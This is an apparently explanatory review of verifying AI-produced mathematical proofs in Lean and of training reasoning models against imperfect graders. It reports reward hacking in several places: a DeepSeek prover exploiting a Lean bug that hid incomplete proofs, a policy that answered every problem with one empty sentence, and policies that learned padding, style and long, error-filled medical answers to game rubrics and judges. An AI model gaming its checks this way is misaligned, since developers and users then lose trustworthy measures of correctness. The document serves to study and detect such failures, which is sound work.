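Lean code released with a paper may not cover the paper's main result. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems released with code (13%), the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Buzzard calls the main theorem in its Lean file, Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive achievement, but it isn't the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It published the code to accompany the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalisations were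 unfinished when OpenAI decided to release them.

The post lists four questions to ask about such code, especially if an AI system wrote it. Does the Lean statement match the one in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement, rather than another one? Is the proof valid when other programs recheck it? In mid-November, nobody had answered all four for many of OpenAI's papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

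When Anthropic asked Buzzard for an opinion on its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to comment until the company had lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Matching the formal statement to the informal one can be even harder. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines define the theorem's terms, including the sporadic groups, which fit none of the regular families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

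The proof is evidence that the definitions don't leave out any group. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a wrong definition had replaced one of the sporadic groups with something else, a real group would be missing, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. But the proof doesn't protect against definitions that are too broad. A list with extra entries still contains every group, so the theorem would still be true but weaker than mathematicians think.

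### A checked theorem and an unchecked manuscript

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the written proof in a paper can be wrong even when the accompanying Lean statement is right and its proof is valid.

They begin with a school-level example, the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They write a bad proof that squares the wrong bracket, giving (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. When they ask GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it returns a valid proof with the correct factors. The kernel accepts that proof, and a user who looked only at the verdict would think the original argument had passed.

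Their main example is OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation by the size of the function F that goes into it:

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

N⁻¹F is the solution, C and K are constants that may depend on m, and the subscript is the number of derivatives included in the measure of size. Controlling m derivatives of the solution takes four extra derivatives of F in the paper and five in the Lean code, so the Lean result is weaker. The two proofs sum different infinite series, whose terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and the inverse fourth power in the code. In two dimensions any power above 2 gives a finite total, so nothing here suggests that the paper's version is wrong,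 but the kernel never checked that version.

In a second example, the paper uses a published theorem to bound the effect of pressure, whereas the Lean proof uses a different argument and gets a bound that involves an additional quantity. If the paper had misapplied the theorem, the Lean proof would not have exposed the mistake.

Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches to the way models produce these translations. A model revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. Nothing in that loop tests whether the code follows the written argument, and if the written argument is wrong, the loop pushes the model to find another one. So the kernel checks every step of the Lean proof, but for the manuscript it works much like an outcome reward, which checks only the final answer. If the theorem at the end is true, a false line in the manuscript can pass as easily as the 86 euros in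 the flag problem.

The authors conclude that OpenAI's manuscript needs the same peer review as any other, though they don't dispute the theorem or claim that the written proof contains an error. Their conclusion seems right. The Lean result is enough for someone who only wants to know whether blow-up occurs, but not for someone who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives. A developer who labelled every line of the manuscript "correct" because Lean had accepted the theorem would risk putting false positives into the training data.

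They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (predicting whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This limits any method meant to work for every text, but people can still compare one paper with its code, as the authors did.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with the help of AI, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. The disproof had no missing steps and the kernel accepted it, but it was not valid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that for one unusual kind of definition, the kernel built an intermediate version that left out part of what the user had written, so that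 part was never checked. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to write a short proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so until the bug was fixed, anyone could have used it to "prove" anything. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the false proof also exploited an unrelated bug in the week-old copy of nanoda that accepted it. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug in the current version.

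Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a kernel, and compared storing proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car that breaks down as well. Two days later, de Moura replied in effect that the false proof had needed two different bugs in two programs. He also had a counterexample, because an OpenAI researcher had used a security-focused AI system after the incident to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found. Those bugs came from a deliberate search, not from false theorems that somebody had believed, but they are direct evidence that a second checker can help.

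In October the developers made rechecking easier by adding a command that runs a proof through the official kernel and four others, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and that proof, under close supervision from Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Users must still trust the official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, and the consistency of standard set theory, which the proof assumes. They must also trust the compiler, since a fault in it could still affect the running program. Another checker, con-ron, guards against compiler faults because it is a translation of con-leche into another language, and the two languages' compilers are unlikely to share a fault.

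### How the Riemann hypothesis passed

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which goes through Buzzard's four questions.

| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
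| Is the statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical |
| Is the proof valid? | The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers accepted it |

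The statement itself takes only a few lines. For every complex number s, if

- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s is not 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2. The second condition excludes the so-called trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Here Lean's zero does no harm, because n = 0 gives −2, the first of them. The third condition is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return something for every input. A mathematician can check all this in a few minutes, provided that the definition of ζ underneath is right. It comes from a library that many people had used and inspected before anyone had a proof to submit, which puts this case in a much stronger position than the classification of finite simple groups.

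The mathematician Andrew Sutherland kept a public log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which he confirmed that the main theorems rest only on the three standard axioms. The sample settings in Lean's guide to Comparator, one of the tools that matched the statements, permit the same three. Sutherland also compared more than 8,000 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte. This rules out a simple way to cheat, which is to change a definition the statement depends on without changing the statement itself.

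Not every program accepted or rejected the proof at first. The bundled versions of con-leche and con-ron were too old to handle one type of definition in the proof and did not process it. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its time limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The log lists these cases separately from rejections.

Claude helped find the proof, write con-leche and run Sutherland's checks. This overlap matters less than it would on a panel of model judges, because each checker applies fixed rules and none relies on Claude to judge whether an inference is right. The programs that accepted the proof also include Bailey's nanoda, so an invalid proof would have passed them all only if nanoda's bugs coincided with those of the others.

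### A proof that nobody had read

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. They read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it, and use the result in other work, where a mistake would probably show up. A machine-checked proof that a program works gets none of this scrutiny because it is too long and dull for anybody to read. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that such proofs couldn't earn the same confidence as ordinary proofs.

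The Riemann proof fits their description of an unreadable proof very well. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post a huge unreadable document. The release therefore consisted of the code and a four-page note that did not contain the proof. The proof was certified before anyone had written a complete version that people could read.

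Hales would not see this as a reason for doubt. He values mathematics for its consistency and its unparalleled reliability in support of science, and on that view exhaustive checking matters more than a reader's approval. He also answers the worry that Lean's logic, called type theory, is unfamiliar to most mathematicians. Benjamin Werner showed in a 1997 paper how to translate ordinary set theory into a close relative of Lean's logic, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets.

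Hales has the better of the argument about whether the theorem is true. DeMillo and his colleagues were right that confidence depends on other people being able to look for mistakes, but reading a proof is not the only way to look for them. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* points out that anyone with a computer could repeat each stage of the certification. The process was still social where it needed judgement, since it relied on experts who had vetted the statement and programmers who had built competing checkers. The older view holds up on understanding, because no kernel can explain the new ideas in the proof. In their own announcement, the communities look forward to that work.

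### Faulty statements in the benchmarks

The Riemann hypothesis got unusual attention, but provers, the models that write formal proofs, are trained and tested on thousands of ordinary problems whose Lean statements have had far less scrutiny. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, June 2026) audited five widely used collections, and its automatic checks produced 4,833 findings.

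That number can include the same flawed problem several times, because the researchers ran the checks on 13 versions of the five collections. Most of the findings are also only warnings. A typical warning is that a formula divides by something that might be zero, which Lean permits by setting the result to 0. Likewise, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean if the numbers are natural numbers. Often another part of the statement rules out the dangerous case. When the researchers had a language model review the warnings for one collection, it dismissed about a third of them. For 398 findings, a program could certify the fault, for instance by producing a counterexample. Half of those were unsound assumptions in one collection, ProverBench.

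Automatic checks can't determine whether a statement means what its author intended. The Lean version of one textbook exercise leaves out the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. Another Lean version requires only a proof of an inequality, although the original problem also requires finding the cases in which the two sides are equal. The researchers tested whether language models could find such mismatches in 92 problems. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of the errors it reported were real. Newer models would probably do better, but a person would still have to decide what the exercise requires.

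Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. One prover then solved three of them and another solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals. In another collection, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates. The two kinds of fault can partly cancel, so a score can look about right despite them.

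In training, the effects don't cancel. Every attempt to prove a false statement should fail, so the prover learns nothing from it, while an easy proof of a statement that is too weak earns full reward. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a real example outside training, in which Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved the Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

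### A prover that profited from a bug

In the best-documented case of a prover exploiting its checker, the fault was in the checking environment rather than in the statement to be proved. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes two models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained with a reward of 1 if Lean verified the proof and 0 otherwise. To the developers' surprise, the smaller model solved 13 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates that the larger one couldn't. They noticed that its proofs often used a particular technique for handling the sizes of finite sets, and presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

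A bug in the version of Lean that DeepSeek used explains at least some of these proofs. Lean has a command that searches the library for useful results while a proof is being written. A finished proof must not contain this command, because it leaves a gap, just as "sorry" does. The bug could suppress the warning about the gap, so an incomplete proof appeared to succeed. *LeanTree* (2025), which introduces a tool for proof search, identified two of the published Putnam proofs as incorrect for this reason. It suggested that the small model might have learned to exploit the command while the large one had not. According to Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, DeepSeek's team has itself reported that the small model exploited the bug.

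Bodla and Yang found more such proofs when they tested the small model on 659 Putnam problems. They compared writing whole proofs directly with a tree search that tries different plans. Every proof in the table compiled and passed a scan for the word "sorry", but listing its axioms showed that it depended on a missing proof.

| Attempts per problem | Proofs removed, direct writing | Proofs removed, tree search |
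|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Although these are small shares of the 659 problems, they are large shares of the problems solved. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* reports that the small model solved only 9 to 11 problems at 32 attempts, depending on how it was prompted. Bodla and Yang do not attribute the higher counts to the tree search, and their data can't show exactly when the model picked up the habit.

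Training could have encouraged exploiting the bug. DeepSeek sampled 32 proofs for each theorem and compared their rewards. If 31 fail and one passes because of the bug, GRPO's formula gives that one an advantage of +5.57, the same as for a single valid proof. The policy could therefore learn to exploit the bug without any plan to deceive. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being told to. That is reassuring about agents that choose how to approach a task, but it is weaker evidence about training, where a prover can find a loophole by chance and then be rewarded for using it again.

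The fault lay in the software around the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that this software reported success although no theorem had gone through ordinary kernel checking. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. A scan for a forbidden word was not enough to catch the problem, so the lesson for developers who use Lean as a reward is to list the axioms of every accepted proof during training as well as afterwards.

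### Step labels from formal tools

All these rewards apply to whole proofs. Formal tools can also label single steps, which provides training data for a process reward model without human graders or sampled continuations. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025), by Kamoi and colleagues, uses the solver Z3 to label steps in logic problems and Isabelle to label steps in formal proofs. The resulting dataset is called FoVer-40K.

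In the logic problems, a step might infer C from two premises, B and "if A then B". The step is valid only if C is true whenever both premises are true. If A and B are true and C is false, both premises are true but the conclusion is false, so the step is wrong. A step that infers B from A and "if A then B" has no such counterexample and passes. This check requires no estimation, so the label is the same every time.

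Kamoi and colleagues check each step independently, which means choosing one of the rules that human graders dispute. In a formal version of the flag problem, step 4 would pass because its totals follow from the wrong figure in step 3.

Unlike labels from continuations, these labels don't depend on whether a model later recovers from a mistake. But labels of this quality are available only for the narrow range of tasks where every premise is already written in a formal language, so the researchers never have to decide what evidence a step may use. A grader trained on these labels and then used on ordinary prose has to determine this itself.

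## Policies trained against learned graders

Developers usually need a learned grader for reasoning in ordinary prose. A grader that does well on a fixed set of solutions may do much worse as a reward, because training favours any output the grader overrates. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues examined this problem in *Reward Under Attack* (2026), using two open process reward models (PRMs). One is the 7-billion-parameter verifier that Alibaba's Qwen team released after comparing ways to label steps. The other, from Kunlun's Skywork team, has versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

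Qwen's grader is meant to identify the first wrong step, so Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward for a whole solution. Skywork's estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, so with that grader, the team used the score after the last step.

### Reworded and corrupted solutions

Before training anything, the researchers had GPT-4o alter solutions from ProcessBench, the expert-labelled test set, and measured how the scores changed. Some alterations affected only the wording, while others should have lowered the score sharply. The table shows average changes for the 7-billion-parameter graders, whose scores run from 0 to 1.

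| Alteration | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Adding an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both graders correctly ignored rewording. Skywork's also responded weakly to invented assumptions. In one example, GPT-4o added to a step about remainders the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20. If nothing later depends on that assumption, a grader that estimates the chance of success shouldn't lower its score much, but a grader that checks correctness should. This reasoning doesn't apply to the questions with changed numbers, because the old solution generally gives the wrong answer to them.

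The paper's results for unrelated questions are inconsistent. According to the main text, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8 and Qwen's hardly changed, but the averages in the appendix show Qwen's scores falling further. In both versions, at least one grader often accepted a solution to a different problem.

In a separate test, the researchers used an optimiser to search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. This worked very well on the smallest grader but much less well on the other two.

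### Training on step scores alone

The researchers then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, with the PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen's grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. Tiwari and colleagues summarise these results as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, which describes the Qwen run better than the Skywork one.

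The policy trained with Skywork's grader wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. The one trained with Qwen's grader answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no mistake, so a grader that looks for wrong steps does not penalize it. Under minimum scoring, adding a step can only lower the reward or leave it unchanged. Once every answer in a group is the same sentence, the rewards are all equal, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

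An empty answer should be less likely to score well with a grader that estimates success, because the solution has to appear to make progress. The policy could rarely solve these problems, but it could imitate the style of successful solutions. This probably explains the difference between the two results, though the graders also differed in size and training data.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a milder version of the Qwen result. Its grader checked only whether each sentence was faithful to a supplied text, and the policy learned to write correct sentences that added no information. In response, the researchers added a penalty based on comparing each sentence with the most similar earlier one.

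### How much of the reward was style

Tiwari and colleagues measured the effect of style in the Skywork run by rewording the trained policy's answers without changing the mathematics, then scoring them again. The answers were to problems from the 2025 AIME, which the policy had not trained on.

| Answers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
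| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that:

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

The other 57% may not come from better reasoning, because rewording can leave an answer's length, structure and false claims in place, and any of these might have earned reward. The 43% is also approximate. If rewording lowers any solution's score by 0.02, as it did on average for the larger Skywork grader, the share due to learned style is closer to 38%.

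Rewording had barely changed the rewards for ordinary solutions, but it removed a good part of the reward for the trained policy's answers. The two tests used different sizes of the Skywork grader, which may explain some of the difference. But a grader can also be insensitive to ordinary variations in style and still have biases that only show up after a policy is trained against it.

### Small policies and hard problems

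These experiments used one small policy, two graders and problems that the policy solved only about one time in 30 (3–4% accuracy). Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run graded with an answer key. Such a run might also have failed to improve accuracy, since the answers in a group all score 0 when they are all wrong. The difficulty of the problems therefore explains some of the lack of progress, but not why the rewards rose so much.

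The grader was also poorly suited to AIME problems. When Skywork released the 1.5-billion-parameter grader in 2024, the company used its average step score to choose among 64 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Compared with taking a single answer, this raised average accuracy over seven mathematics tests from 56.5% to 60.7%, but reduced the number of right answers on the 30 AIME problems from four to three.

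The danger remains with easier problems. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained policies on more ordinary mathematics problems and found that training directly on combined PRM scores raised those scores while correctness stayed flat. They also showed that the scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder ones.

### Step scores that helped

Other researchers have used PRMs as rewards successfully. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* lists several earlier cases, including one that used line-by-line scores to train models to write code. Rahman and colleagues got better results from their learned verifier than from an answer key, after adding format rules to block the worst exploit. In most of the newer methods, though, an answer key limits what the PRM can reward.

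Agrawal and colleagues use the process reward model (PRM) only when every answer in a group is wrong. When a group has both right and wrong answers, they grade with the answer key alone. They report that this improved average accuracy across six tests by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The method could still encourage padding in groups where every answer is wrong, because it credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. If every step scores 0.8, the first step is credited with 4 in a five-step answer and 8 in a ten-step answer.

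Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, add a step-based bonus to the usual reward for a right answer. The bonus is the full process reward model (PRM) score if the answer is right, and that score minus the average for all wrong answers in the group if it is wrong. In one example, a policy was asked to find the largest value of a fraction with four variables, and it set all four variables equal without justification. The solution was wrong but well presented and scored 0.736, but the average for wrong answers in its group was 0.643, so its bonus was only 0.093.

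Their grader was a modified version of the Qwen PRM whose reward had produced the empty answers. With eight attempts per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 74.9% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 68.4% when trained on final answers alone. Without the subtraction it reached 67.8%, so the PRM helped only when it was prevented from giving wrong answers a bonus on average. These methods need an answer key, which many of the tasks where a learned grader would be most useful lack.

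Grading steps with a fixed program has its own problems. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used a program to reward a very small policy for calculations that matched those in a reference solution. The program did not check the logic connecting the calculations. The policy solved 63.7% of grade-school problems, compared with 53.8% for a policy rewarded for final answers. But in a sample of 45 solutions, only 22% of its reasoning was logically well formed, compared with 40% for the other policy.

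### Grading open-ended answers by criterion

For questions without an answer key, such as requests for medical advice, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights, and have a language model decide which ones an answer meets. The reward is

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

where each w is the weight of a criterion and each g is 1 if the verifier considers that criterion met and 0 if not.

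In the Scale AI study *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and science questions. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same answers by the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

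Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria where the policy had newly gained credit. They counted a credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it, and calculated the incorrect share by weight.

| Verifier | Agreement with panel before training (medicine) | Incorrect new credits, medicine | Incorrect new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
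| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A verifier with 83% agreement can still give many incorrect credits. Suppose an answer meets 25 of 100 criteria, and the verifier misses 7 of those and wrongly credits 10 others. It agrees with the panel on 83 criteria, but 10 of its 28 credits, or 36%, are wrong. Training then makes the kind of answer that earned those credits more common.

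With the weak verifier on medical questions, larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. The panel rated their answers higher overall, but a similar share of their new credits was incorrect.

The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at training step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as a loss of a quarter of the gain, but the loss calculated from the published scores is closer to a fifth. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

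Some of the strong verifier's "incorrect" credits may reflect ordinary disagreement. In a separate comparison with medical experts, the strong verifier scored 80.2 for agreement with their judgments, about the same as the panel members, who scored 79.7 to 80.9. The weak verifier scored 76.3. The two verifiers were about four points apart on fixed answers, but the difference in training was very large.

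### What the verifiers got wrong

A language model sorted more than 53,000 incorrect credits by cause. In 36%, the verifier gave full credit when the answer met only part of the criterion, such as making one of two required recommendations. In 35%, it credited something the answer didn't state. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors, but in similar proportions.

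The second kind of error resembles the dispute over entailment. A reader may reasonably infer a point that the answer never states, so whether to credit it depends on how explicit the rubric's author wanted the answer to be. The grading prompt required an answer to meet every part of a criterion, but that rule didn't resolve every question about what an answer implies.

It is hard to tell which of an ordinary judge's preferences a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore added known preferences to the judges, such as one for answers that contain self-praise. Policies learned to exploit these preferences in six of eight settings.

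Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect the problem without a panel. They have the policy write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, although the training reward was still rising. A developer could use this plateau as a signal to stop training.

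### Criteria missing from the rubric

Even training against the strong verifier produced a policy that wrote worse answers by some standards. The three panel models compared its medical answers with the original model's, and they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics but the original on 78.4% when they judged without them. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

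| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

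A more accurate verifier can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric, because it can only correct verdicts on the criteria that are there. For example, a rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria, none of which mentions false statements. Suppose a short, accurate answer meets three of them, and a long answer with four falsehoods meets five. A weak verifier might wrongly credit the long answer with two more, scoring it 0.7 against 0.3. A perfect verifier would lower that to 0.5, but training would still favour the long answer.

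The two faults can occur together, so a better verifier may still reduce the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The judges who worked without rubrics still had instructions, which named five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but it directly penalizes what the policy had learned to do. The 78.4% therefore depends partly on what the researchers thought the rubrics had left out. On HealthBench questions, overall quality dropped much less in the same kind of comparison, by 0.24 points.

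Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving errors more weight, adding criteria for specific faults, or updating the rubrics during training. They have not yet tested these changes. A criterion that forbids false statements would require the verifier to check every claim in the answer instead of looking for a few expected ones.

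## Errors injected into a verifier on purpose

When training with a learned grader produces a bad policy, it is hard to tell which of the grader's errors caused the problem, because nobody has a full list of them. Some researchers start with a verifier that is nearly always right, such as an answer key or a set of program tests, and add errors of a kind they choose. Many early experiments used random errors, and the policies often still learned surprisingly well.

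### Why errors might only slow learning

Suppose a verifier scores each answer 1 or 0. A right answer earns 1 unless the verifier rejects it by mistake, so its average reward is 1 minus the false negative rate. A wrong answer earns 1 only if the verifier accepts it by mistake, so its average reward is the false positive rate. On average, right answers earn more than wrong ones by

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

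GRPO subtracts the group's average from every score, so the policy can learn only from the difference between how often the verifier accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. This difference, J, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to predict how training ends. They reduce the policy to a choice between good and bad solutions, where p is the probability of a bad one, and derive

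rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of learning. If J is above zero, bad solutions die out and accuracy approaches 100%. At zero the policy drifts without improving, and below zero bad solutions take over. As long as J is positive, its size affects the speed of learning but not the outcome, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". The exception is a question that the policy never answers correctly, because p then stays at 1.

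In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi give measured error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

The ratio J / σ is the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers. When half the answers are right, it is 2.0 for a perfect verifier, 1.8 for the rule checker and 1.0 for the judge. The theory therefore predicts that training with this judge would start at about half the speed but end in the same place.

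Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But Gupta and Joshi reported that policies trained at a J of 0.3 ended up scoring 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 without errors. Longer training might have closed that gap. They also reported that false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

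### Policies that tolerated random errors

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a random share of mathematics questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed, J (the share of right answers rewarded minus the share of wrong answers rewarded) is only 0.2, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from about 5% on MATH-500 to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. With half of the questions reversed, J is 0, and training failed.

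Lv and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that already reason well, and they tested none with more than 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% when grading was reversed on 30% of questions, even though the theory predicts slow learning at that level of error (J = 0.4).

Another of their experiments makes the Qwen result weaker evidence about verifiers. They rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "first I need to", without checking its answers, and it still peaked at 70.21% before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case, in which random rewards raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the same test. That model could also complete more than half of the test's problems when given the first 60% of their text, so it had probably seen them before. If almost any reward brings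 out what a model already knows, a high score despite noisy rewards is weak evidence that the model could learn something new from them.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) mostly used programming tasks instead. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, each with three tests, and reversed all the test results for randomly chosen problems. With up to 20% of problems reversed, the average score on held-out problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the score without errors. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

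The title is stronger than the findings. The evaluation used only 90 held-out problems, the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points, and the researchers decline to name a general threshold. They also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the verifier had no lasting blind spots for the policy to exploit.

Reversing the scores of a whole group of answers is also a fairly mild error under GRPO, because it turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − e)A − eA = (1 − 2e)A. At an error rate of 20%, the average advantage is still 60% of its usual size. If all four answers in a group are right, reversing every score leaves the scores equal and does no harm. Reversing just one would make a right answer look like the only wrong one and give it an advantage of −1.73.

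When Plesner and colleagues reversed individual answers or test results at a rate of 10%, the best scores of two models fell by about 3 to 5 points, although each figure comes from only one or two runs. Lv and colleagues had expected errors on individual answers to matter little.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested "rate, not fate" more directly. The researchers added false positives and false negatives to the grading of grade-school problems, then gave two small Qwen models more computation by sampling more answers per question, but the loss of accuracy persisted. The theory concerns longer training rather than more samples, so this experiment only approximates the test it calls for. Gupta and Joshi point to another possible reason for lasting losses. Rad and colleagues' result assumes no KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original model. With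 that penalty, the policy settles at a compromise that depends on J.

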